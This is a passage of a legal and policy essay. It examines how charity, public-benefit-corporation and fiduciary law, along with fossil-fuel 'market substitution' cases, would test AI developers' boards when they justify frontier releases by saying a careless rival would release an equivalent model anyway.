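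The lesson for an AI charity is mostly about the order in which directors act. Before they commit to pursuing the charity's purpose through a huge commercial business, they should know what the existing approach could still achieve, what other routes exist, and why the new one serves the purpose better. If their argument relies on a rival being careless, they should identify that rival and examine the evidence about its conduct before the vote. A board that decides to raise the money first and finds the careless rival afterwards is in much the same position as the hospital's trustees.

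The case wouldn't bind a court judging OpenAI, because the New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, and the judge was applying New York's statute on sales of charitable assets. The hospital existed to run a hospital, treat certain illnesses and maintain a postgraduate medical school, according to Quimbee's *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, so closing it was hard to reconcile with its purpose. OpenAI's purpose, to benefit all of humanity, is much broader. Either staying at the frontier or leaving it could serve that purpose, so the duty of obedience rules out very little by itself. A case against the directors would depend on whether they really chose their course for the sake of the mission.

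Delaware's own leading case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), supports the same conclusion. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by the rules for corporations, which are looser than those for trustees. But it also said that people who control such a charity have a special duty to advance its goals, and that an action posing a palpable threat to those goals is outside the charity's powers. An undocumented claim about rivals might satisfy the looser rules, but it would be a much weaker defense against evidence that the charity's own products endangered the people it exists to benefit.

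### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

Very few people can bring a case like this. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and for OpenAI the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, Delaware and California used their powers to set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI has 28 numbered terms, and Delaware's safety conditions are much the same as California's.

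The most important term requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The company's certificate of incorporation must contain this rule, which replaces the balancing that a PBC's directors normally do.

The Foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, and a contract must give that committee an effective right to approve what the company does about safety. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend every board meeting and must receive the same information as the directors.

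These terms create a difficulty for directors who use the frontier-presence argument, because the argument is a claim about safety. If the company's directors approve a release on the ground that it keeps a careless rival from leading, they have described a safety decision and may not count any gain to stockholders in its favour. They may still count revenue as a means to the mission, for example because it pays for safety research. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", so a board might treat a contract for computing power as ordinary business and balance interests in the usual way. That would make it harder for the board to defend the same contract on safety grounds later.

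The Foundation's directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", which more or less writes the duty of obedience into the agreement. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change in its mission, or any weakening of the Foundation's right to appoint the directors. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company four times. California's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given it accurate information and on the business not changing materially in a way that makes that information out of date. These are stronger tools than most charity regulators have, but none is a stopping criterion. The committee may halt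 a release, but no term obliges it to in any particular case.

Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still inherently contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Similarly, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried pointed out to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had selected the current board.

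The conditions partly address the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. An attorney general who wanted to know whether these directors and the committee have real control could start by asking for an example of a release that the committee delayed or refused.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* left undecided

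Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024 over its turn from charity to business. The case went to trial on claims that OpenAI and two of its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying that substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury didn't rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). It also didn't decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

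Neither OpenAI's directors nor their critics can cite the case as a ruling on whether the directors' commercial path was faithful to the mission. The result does matter for timing, because a prediction about rivals may take many years to prove right or wrong, and a private plaintiff who waits to find out may lose the right to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim against people who hold charitable assets, which allows more time to see whether the prediction was right.

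### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

No charity controls Anthropic, so its directors follow the three-way balancing that Delaware's statute requires of every PBC. Under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a court will treat directors as having done their duty if the decision

- was informed,
- was disinterested, and
- was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

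The double negative makes the last condition very easy to meet. Directors meet it if one sensible person could have approved the decision, even if most would have voted against it. Thoughtful people disagree about whether Anthropic does more good than harm, which is enough to satisfy the condition. A plaintiff would instead have to argue that the decision was uninformed or that the directors had a conflict of interest.

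The statute also doesn't set weights for the interests directors must balance, so they needn't put safety first, even in a decision about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's company, by contrast, must consider only the mission in such decisions. It is a little surprising that the developer better known for caution has the looser legal rule on safety.

The same leniency protects a board that decides to stop. In an ordinary company, directors who openly put a social purpose ahead of stockholders' returns can lose in court. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court refused to let the controlling stockholders of craigslist, the classified advertising site, defend measures against eBay by appealing to the site's community spirit. The directors of a PBC have a much stronger defense. If they were informed and had no conflict, they could delay a model for a year at great expense, and a court would very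 probably leave the decision alone. If they release the model instead, they can't truthfully tell the public that their duty to stockholders gave them no choice.

Few people could challenge them in either direction. Section 365 gives members of the public no claim based on their interest in the public benefit, so someone who fears that Anthropic's models will cause a catastrophe cannot sue for breach of the balancing duty. Only stockholders can, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

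Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for shareholders to sue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 given by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Without the listing, shareholders would have needed 2% of the company to sue, or about $30 billion of stock at that price. They now need only about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, which a small pension fund or a group of worried employees could put together.

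Plaintiffs who won would still get little money. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance that involves no conflict of interest doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the certificate says otherwise. A plaintiff would mainly hope for an order that blocked the decision or made the board decide again. But a company that wanted an enforceable promise could write a stricter rule into its certificate.

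### Being informed about a prediction

Most decisions about chips, contracts and staff fall under the duty of care and the business judgment rule, which puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. To show that directors were uninformed, a plaintiff has to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is a famous case in which directors lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on his 20-minute talk. The directors had no valuation study and hadn't read the merger agreement, and nobody asked how he had arrived at $55. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they had no basis for knowing whether the price was fair, even though it was well above the market price and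 they were experienced business people.

Anthropic's board could easily accept a prediction about rivals with as little questioning as the directors in *Van Gorkom* gave the $55 share price. Suppose management tells the directors that a competitor will release an equally capable model within three months, so holding Claude back would achieve nothing. The directors may rely on officers and experts in good faith, but the court in *Van Gorkom* would not accept blind reliance. They should ask how management arrived at three months, how accurate the company's earlier forecasts about that competitor were, and how sure management is. They should also ask whether the competitor is really less careful. An answer of "we don't know" to one of these questions wouldn't make the decision negligent, but failing to ask them might.

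*Van Gorkom* places only a limited constraint on directors. The decision was controversial, and the next year Delaware changed its law to let companies exempt directors from damages of this kind. A court will also rarely find gross negligence where the board held several meetings and received written advice. The decision requires boards to follow a process, but a well-advised board can do that and still believe a convenient forecast.

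### Watching the central risk

Directors must also keep monitoring the company after they have made a decision. The modern rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), about a health care company that paid around $250 million after federal charges over illegal payments to doctors. The judge said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. They are liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore the information it provides. Such a failure counts as disloyalty, so the company's certificate can't excuse them from damages. The judge also warned that this may be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

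For more than twenty years plaintiffs nearly always lost. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go forward against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Blue Bell made only food, so food safety was its central risk, but the board had no committee for it and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings that apparently never reached the directors. The plaintiff had used a stockholder's right to inspect company records, and because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, the court inferred that the directors had not discussed it. In 2025 Delaware limited this inspection right mainly to formal board papers, which makes the minutes even more important.

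A frontier developer's board has to monitor the danger of the company's own models, as Blue Bell's board had to monitor listeria. If the board justifies growth by saying the company is unusually careful, it should receive regular reports on whether that is true. The reports should cover failed safety tests, overdue safeguards, incidents inside the company and the company's effect on the pace of the field. If the directors never see such reports, believing that a rival would be worse is no defence to a claim of this type, just as Blue Bell's directors couldn't have defended themselves by showing that other ice cream makers had worse contamination.

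*Caremark* claims work best when the company has broken the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, and a board could argue that catastrophic AI risk is closer to a business risk than to lawbreaking. That argument weakened when California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Where that law applies, a developer that ignores its framework breaks the law as well as taking a bad risk. The plaintiff also sues on the company's behalf for the company's own losses, so harm to the public counts only if it costs the company something.

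### What could make a court look harder

The people who decide how fast Anthropic grows can make billions of dollars from its growth. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. At $88.91 a share, each holding was worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave more than $4 billion. A 10% rise in the share price would add over $400 million to that remainder.

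Delaware law generally doesn't treat a director's stock ownership as a conflict of interest. In an ordinary company, owning stock gives directors the same interest as the stockholders they serve. Section 365 extends this view to PBCs, providing that stock ownership alone does not create a conflict in a balancing decision. The logic is weaker there, because a PBC's directors are supposed to weigh stockholders' interests against other people's, and their shares give them a reason to favour one side, but judges must still follow the statute. The result would be different if a director had a separate stake, such as a large holding in the supplier on the other side of a computing contract. If that tainted the board's approval, the court might apply *entire fairness*, its strictest test, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

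Enhanced scrutiny falls between these extremes. It comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), in which the oil company Unocal fought off a hostile bid from the investor T. Boone Pickens. Directors who resist a takeover may sincerely be protecting the company, but they are also protecting their own positions, so the court wanted a stricter test than the business judgment rule. Such directors must have investigated the supposed threat properly and responded in proportion to it.

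Delaware courts apply *Unocal* to takeover defences and interference with stockholders' votes. Extending it to decisions about building AI is an analogy, not current law, and a plaintiff who asked a judge to apply it to a training run would probably lose.

It is still the closest match in corporate law for the frontier-presence argument, since in both cases directors point to a danger outside the company and choose a response that also benefits them. Under the first requirement, an AI company's board would have to identify the careless rival and show how it had investigated that rival. Under the second, the board would have to explain why it needed to accelerate this much when a smaller step might have been enough.

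In 2020 the pipeline company Williams adopted a harsh defence against activist investors, although no activist was threatening it. A Delaware judge struck the defence down the next year, holding that a general worry about activism was too hypothetical to justify it. The argument that someone less careful would do it has the same weakness if the board can't say who or when. Directors could voluntarily adopt the *Unocal* questions with little effort, and if they can answer them, they will almost certainly satisfy the looser tests too. In environmental and planning cases, courts have examined more directly the claim that someone else would do it anyway.

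### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

A court decides only after someone sues, so at Anthropic it matters more who can win a vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general stockholder vote elects the other three, according to Zinner. The trust began in 2023 with one seat out of five, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 registration statement that the trust can also generally remove the directors it elects.

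The founders hold a single special share through a jointly owned company. The share has no financial value but carries 50.1% of the general vote, so the founders can fill the other three seats and decide almost everything else that goes to stockholders. Issuing more shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among ordinary stockholders, Lichtenberg reports, and it disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public stockholders divide the remaining 49.9% and will generally lose if they disagree with the founders.

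If the four trust-elected directors wanted to hold back a model and the other three did not, the four would win, and the founders' share would not give anyone an extra vote on the board. The trustees could not order the model held back themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so their power is to choose directors and give advice. Existing trustees also choose new trustees, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

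But the trust can lose its power. Gioino reports that before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the earlier certificate, under which one way of changing the arrangements required 85% of the voting power. Fried liked the investors' power to end the trust because it would discourage the trustees from going too far. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees receive a class of stock that has no financial value and carries votes only on certain matters.

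That gives formal power to employees, who have already decided one such dispute at another company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the directors who acted, reportedly in part over safety, ended up with the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman kept his job and they left the board. Fried and Reiter found the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, and the parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights.

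Two failures are a small sample, and an ice cream licence is very different from a dangerous model. Still, the failures suggest that Anthropic's trust-elected directors would be in a stronger position if the founders and staff had agreed in advance to the conditions for stopping. Directors who invoked a condition everyone had accepted would be harder to portray as having seized the company, and they could show a judge the agreement.

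### How an undocumented claim would fare

Suppose a board has approved a major acceleration because "someone less careful would do it anyway", and has no record of who that someone was, what evidence the board saw or which alternatives it considered. The likely results below are estimates, because no court has ruled on such a case.

| Standard | Question asked | Likely result for the undocumented claim |
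|---|---|---|
| Duty of obedience (a charity) | Did the directors choose this course for the sake of the purpose, after considering alternatives? | In real danger if an attorney general sues |
| Mission-only rule (OpenAI's company, on safety) | Did the directors consider anything except the mission? | Hard to defend, with no record of what they considered |
| Section 365 balancing (a PBC) | Was the decision informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person could approve? | Probably survives, unless the plaintiff shows that the board knew almost nothing |
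| Duty of care and business judgment rule | Were the directors grossly negligent in informing themselves? | Usually survives; damages unlikely even if it fails |
| *Caremark* oversight | Did the board make a good-faith effort to monitor its central risk? | No defence if the board received no safety reports |
| Enhanced scrutiny (by analogy only) | Were there reasonable grounds for seeing a threat, and was the response proportionate? | Fails |
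| Entire fairness (a real conflict) | Were the process and the price fair? | Fails |

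## How courts have tested the claim that someone else would do it anyway

Mining and oil companies often tell courts that blocking their projects would achieve nothing, because customers would buy the same fuel from another supplier. Lawyers call this *market substitution*. If other suppliers would replace every ton a company leaves in the ground, substitution is perfect and the project adds nothing to the harm. If they would replace only some of that fuel, the project is responsible for the harm from the rest.

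An AI developer makes nearly the same claim as a coal company when it says that a rival would release an equally capable model anyway. The developer usually adds that the rival would be less careful, which coal companies seldom need to argue.

### Coal leases in Wyoming

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has examined perfect substitution more closely than any other court, in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau, which manages public land, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming to keep two mines running, one for about four more years and the other for about nine. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that much coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008.

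The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to compare a project's environmental effects with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bureau concluded that the leases would make no appreciable difference to carbon dioxide emissions, because other mines would supply the coal. It relied on government forecasts that population, electricity demand and coal use would all grow. Environmental groups replied that replacement coal would cost more, so power companies would burn less of it, but they gave the Bureau no data for this either.

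The court asked whether the Bureau's reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious", a very deferential test that puts the burden of proof on the challengers. The Bureau still lost, because it had only its own statements to show that other mines could fill a gap of 230 million tons at a comparable price. One of its main sources included a forecast in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and consumption was 16% lower. The Bureau had even written that the replacement coal would be more expensive and worse for the environment, which is hard to reconcile with its assumption that people would burn just as much coal. The judges added that they would have rejected that assumption even with more data, because it contradicted basic supply and demand.

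On appeal, Wyoming made a better argument, that the replacement coal would come from neighbouring mines with the same low costs. The court refused to rely on it because the Bureau had not given that reason when it made its decision. A board could have the same trouble if its lawyers find a convincing example of a careless rival only after the vote.

The court did not require the Bureau of Land Management to be certain or to use an economic model, although a suitable model existed. It accepted that an agency may choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons. It also left the leases in place, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The Bureau's *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018) was its second attempt at the analysis.

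An AI company's directors might say that nobody can forecast a technology this new, an excuse similar to one the Tenth Circuit considered. In 1983 the Supreme Court had let the nuclear regulator assume that a permanent waste store would never leak. That assumption played a limited part in the decision, the regulator had overstated the harm elsewhere in its analysis, and the question lay at the frontiers of science. The coal assumption, by contrast, was central to the choice and made the project look better, and Judge Bobby Baldock stressed in a separate opinion that the question was one of economics. Whether a competitor will release a model this spring is mostly a business question, however advanced the model is. Directors who have to guess at the answer would have a stronger case if the rest of their calculation was pessimistic about their own company.

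### A coal mine in New South Wales

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Gloucester Resources sought permission to dig an open-cut mine near the Australian town of Gloucester for coking coal, which is used to make steel. The company argued that other mines would meet the demand if this one didn't open. Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court refused permission. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), his review of the latest expert evidence, including evidence on demand for coal, allowed him to dismiss this substitution defence. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, he also rejected the *carbon leakage* argument that strictness in one place moves emissions to another.

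On the facts, he wasn't satisfied that new mines abroad would open to supply the missing coal. He also reasoned, as a matter of principle, that a project's unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical other project might have the same impact.

That principle would defeat a developer who argues only that a rival would do the same thing, but it doesn't quite apply if the developer argues that the rival would do something worse, because the choice is then between a smaller harm and a larger one. A court persuaded by Preston's reasoning would still have to ask whether the worse rival was any less hypothetical than the foreign mines.

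The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, points out that Preston was deciding for himself whether the mine should go ahead, not reviewing whether somebody else had decided lawfully. The refusal also rested mainly on social and economic grounds, according to Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019). A judge reviewing a company board's decision could not make the decision afresh, and probably could not rely on those social and economic grounds either.

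### Shell's sales of other companies' oil

Shell eventually won with a version of this argument, after first losing. In 2021 a Dutch district court, ruling for the environmental group Milieudefensie, ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030 compared with 2019. The order covered the emissions of customers who burn Shell's fuel. Shell had argued that other suppliers would take over its sales, but the court thought any reduction in greenhouse gases would help.

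The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, mainly because climate science does not provide a reduction percentage for any individual company. The court also considered substitution. Shell had produced only about a third of the oil and gas behind its customers' reported emissions, and had bought the rest from other producers and resold it. Because the order let Shell choose how to comply, Shell could stop reselling, and the producers would find another trader.

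Shell's economist, Richard Druce, supported this with a study of Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 disturbed the oil market for only a few months. Milieudefensie answered that Shell was much harder to replace, since its trading arm has tankers, refineries and storage and also lends money to producers. According to research it cited, if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 20% to 60% of the production given up, and other suppliers would replace the remaining 40% to 80%.

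The judges found this evidence irrelevant because it concerned production across a whole country, and a cut in production is harder for others to offset than one company's cut in sales. Whoever took over Shell's sales could also hire its tankers and storage. Milieudefensie had to show that the order would reduce emissions but had not done so.

This judgment's distinction between reselling and producing makes it weak support for most of what frontier developers do, although a developer might cite it to show that courts accept displacement. A company that sells access to a model no better than several others on the market is like Shell as a reseller. Its customers could switch quickly, and its withdrawal might change very little. A company that trains the most capable model yet is more like a producer, because nobody else has that model to sell. The displacement claim is therefore strongest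 for companies that are not advancing the frontier, which is a problem for anyone using it to argue that a company needs to be there.

The Hague judges also called the order's possible effect on other fossil fuel investors too speculative to count. An AI developer that claims to shape industry norms is claiming the same type of effect. If it relies on this court's treatment of substitution, it would have to explain why its influence on other developers deserves more weight than the possible influence of the order Milieudefensie sought.

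The court still held that companies like Shell must limit their emissions even where no specific rule requires it. It said that investments in new oil and gas fields may conflict with this duty, but it didn't have to decide that question. Milieudefensie therefore calls the ruling a solid basis for new climate lawsuits. Milieudefensie's appeal is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, where Shell argued in May 2026 that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Shell says the Supreme Court will examine whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their decision adequately. Judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

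### Small contributions, and deference to agencies

People often confuse the claim that others would do this harm *instead* with the claim that others are doing similar harm *as well*. The US Supreme Court addressed the second claim in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, arguing that regulation would make no real difference while emissions from China and India were growing. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts could sue. It reasoned that a cut in American emissions would slow the growth of the world total whatever other countries did, and that governments usually tackle big problems a step at a time.

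China wasn't going to build more power stations because Americans drove cleaner cars, so the growth in China's emissions didn't cancel the American cut. Similarly, a rival's training run shows that an AI company is only one source of danger, not that the rival would do more if the company did less. The Court went on to hold that the agency had power to regulate greenhouse gases because they are air pollutants, and that the agency had given no lawful reason for declining to decide whether they endanger the public. The case didn't concern company directors, but the distinction is useful to a board because a paper headed "competitors are building this too" may contain no evidence that competitors would do more if the company did less.

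More recently, the Supreme Court has made NEPA challenges much harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for approving the line without studying the extra drilling and refining it would bring. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Agencies needn't consider the effects of other projects separate in time and place from the one under review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that the bedrock principle of these cases is, "in a word: Deference", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). The White House had also recently rescinded the NEPA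 regulations that the Tenth Circuit relied on in the Wyoming case.

A court today might examine the Bureau's economics less closely. The other half of the Wyoming ruling is more likely to survive, because an agency must still give a reasonable explanation, and the Tenth Circuit found no analysis there to defer to. *Seven County* also wouldn't help a board that approves a release because of what a rival would do. An agency may sometimes leave other people's projects out of its analysis, but such a board has made the rival's conduct part of its reasons.

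Norway's Supreme Court went the other way in November 2026. In *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), it held unanimously that officials must assess the emissions from burning a field's oil and gas before they approve the field. It also held, by six votes to five, that they must consider those emissions together with the total from other existing and approved Norwegian projects. An AI board that approves computing contracts one at a time could similarly consider each contract together with those it has already approved.

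*Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the ruling invalidated the approvals of three North Sea developments, but that two were already in production and did not have to stop. The mining in Wyoming continued too, and *Seven County* confirmed that a faulty analysis does not always require a court to suspend the project, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. By the time a judge examines the claim that rivals would build a model anyway, the model will probably be in use.

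### A standard of proof for boards

The burden of proof explains a good deal of these results. Gloucester Resources had to persuade a judge to approve its mine, Milieudefensie had to persuade judges that an order would work, and both failed. Counterfactuals are hard to prove, so whoever has to prove one is likely to lose. Someone who sued to make an AI developer withdraw a model could lose as Milieudefensie did, even if the developer never showed that a rival's model would replace it.

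Directors deciding how to vote are in a different position because they are the ones asserting that a rival would act, and their company knows more about the market than its critics do. A fair standard for them, drawn mostly from the Wyoming case, would be to count displacement only as far as the evidence before the board at the time supports it. If that evidence suggests that a rival would replace half the harm, the company should treat the other half as its own, and if there is no evidence, it should treat all the harm as its own. Directors needn't be certain, but they should address any evidence against displacement in their own papers.

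No court has imposed this standard on a company's board, and the fuel cases are an imperfect guide to how a court would treat one. Apart from Shell, they concern public decisions, usually under statutes that require officials to study the alternatives. Company directors have no such statute, and courts usually review their decisions leniently. Fuel is also far more interchangeable than AI. A power station can easily burn another mine's coal, whereas models differ in what they can do, their safeguards and who may use them. Economists can use decades of prices to estimate how buyers respond to more expensive coal, but they have no comparable data for an unreleased model.

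The largest difference between the coal cases and AI is timing. Coal that one company leaves in the ground may stay there, so the cases are mostly about how much fuel people burn in total. A rival may well produce an equivalent AI model eventually, so the issue is how long that takes.

### Testing the claim that a rival would release the same model

Suppose management proposes to release a powerful model before adequate safeguards exist, and tells the board that a competitor would release the same thing anyway. The directors could first ask how much of the harm would still occur if the company held back. Even for oil, the research that Milieudefensie cited found replacement of 40% to 80%. If that range had applied to the Wyoming leases, refusing them would have prevented between 76 and 229 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Management repeats the Bureau's mistake if it assumes that all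 of the harm would still occur.

If the rival's model is more expensive, slower or less capable, some people who would have used the company's model will use an older one or none, including some who would have misused it. The Bureau got into difficulty because it described the replacement coal as inferior but assumed that people would burn the same amount. AI developers risk a similar contradiction when they tell customers that no competitor's model is nearly as good, but tell their directors that a competitor would immediately fill the gap.

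The argument also depends on who the rival is. The Hague court accepted that Shell's emissions could rise while the world's fell, if its gas replaced another supplier's coal. This is the best precedent in these cases for the frontier-presence argument, because the court recognised that a supplier can do good by displacing something worse. But the reasoning holds only if the customer would otherwise have burned coal. Gas that replaces wind power does harm, and so might a careful developer's model that mostly takes customers from another careful developer. The board therefore needs to identify a specific company and a reason to think its release would be worse. Citing "an authoritarian government" is not enough if the customers are American banks that would never buy from one.

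Speed matters most, and algebra shows how it interacts with the other factors. Suppose adequate safeguards are T months away and the rival will be ready to release an equally capable model in t months, whatever the company does. Each use of the rival's model does m times as much harm as a use of the company's. If the company releases now, it keeps a share k of users after the rival arrives. One unit of harm is the harm done in one month if everybody uses the company's model.

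If the company withholds its model until the safeguards are ready, the harm before then is m(T − t). If it releases now, the harm is t + (T − t)[k + m(1 − k)]. Releasing is better only when

(T − t)(m − 1)k > t.

The left side is the harm avoided by keeping users away from the rival, and the right side is the harm done in the months when nobody else would have offered such a model. If safeguards are a year away and the rival is 50% more harmful (m = 1.5), the results are as follows.

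| Rival's delay | Share of users the company must keep from the rival |
|---|---|
| 1 month | more than 18% |
| 2 months | more than 40% |
| 3 months | more than 67% |
| 4 months or longer | no share is enough |

These figures are only an illustration and leave out the model's benefits, but they show why "a rival would do it anyway" is incomplete without a date. A release can be justified when a rival is three weeks behind but not when it is six months behind, even if the rival is certain to catch up.

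The comparison also favors the company too much, because the company could wait and release its model on the same day as the rival, avoiding the harm of the early months while still competing for users afterwards. Releasing first helps only through the *extra* users it wins, so that extra share replaces k. If releasing first wins an additional 10% of users, it is justified only when the rival is less than about 17 days behind. Anthropic's early conduct fits this reasoning, since it held back the first Claude until the gap with public models had narrowed. Waiting loses revenue and requires some idea of when the rival will be ready. But a company that says it would rather not release, and releases only because others will, should have little reason to object to letting them go first.

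The algebra took the rival's delay as fixed, but the company's own release can shorten it by showing competitors what is possible and giving them a reason to hurry. A rival's quick response is therefore poor evidence that it would have moved as quickly alone. Suppose the rival would have needed six months, but the release makes it finish in three. The directors will see a competing model arrive after three months and conclude that their forecast was right. Had they held back, the harm before the safeguards were ready would have been 9 units, not the 13.5 that a three-month delay implies.

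Long-term investments can have the same effect on the company that makes them. Milieudefensie argued, and Shell did not dispute, that new oil infrastructure may lock suppliers in, because once they have paid for it they can sell cheaply and have a strong incentive to keep producing. Multi-year computing contracts could lock in an AI developer in the same way. Its directors may later find that powerful AI is coming anyway, partly because of the contracts they signed.

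## The evidence a board should ask for, and what the record shows

The inequality for staying at the frontier needs figures for norm-shaping, displacement, relative care and acceleration, and by December 2026 there was some public evidence on each. Much of it shows that something happened after Anthropic acted, which is easy to mistake for proof that Anthropic caused it. Directors can guard against this mistake by writing down, before they look at the record, what they would expect to see if the causal claim were false.

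### Whether rivals changed because of Anthropic

Safety frameworks are Anthropic's best case. It published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

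Other pressures could explain those dates even if the claim were false. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests frontier models, helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the whole industry in the same month. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by early 2025, and Meta and xAI published theirs just as that deadline arrived.

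Government pressure therefore explains the timing of the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. The example better explains their content, because most of them copy its basic design of requiring a safeguard when a model reaches a dangerous capability. A board could reasonably conclude that Anthropic improved these policies and led rivals to adopt some of them sooner, but it should count only that difference. If a rival would have adopted the same policy a year later anyway, the benefit is one year of the policy.

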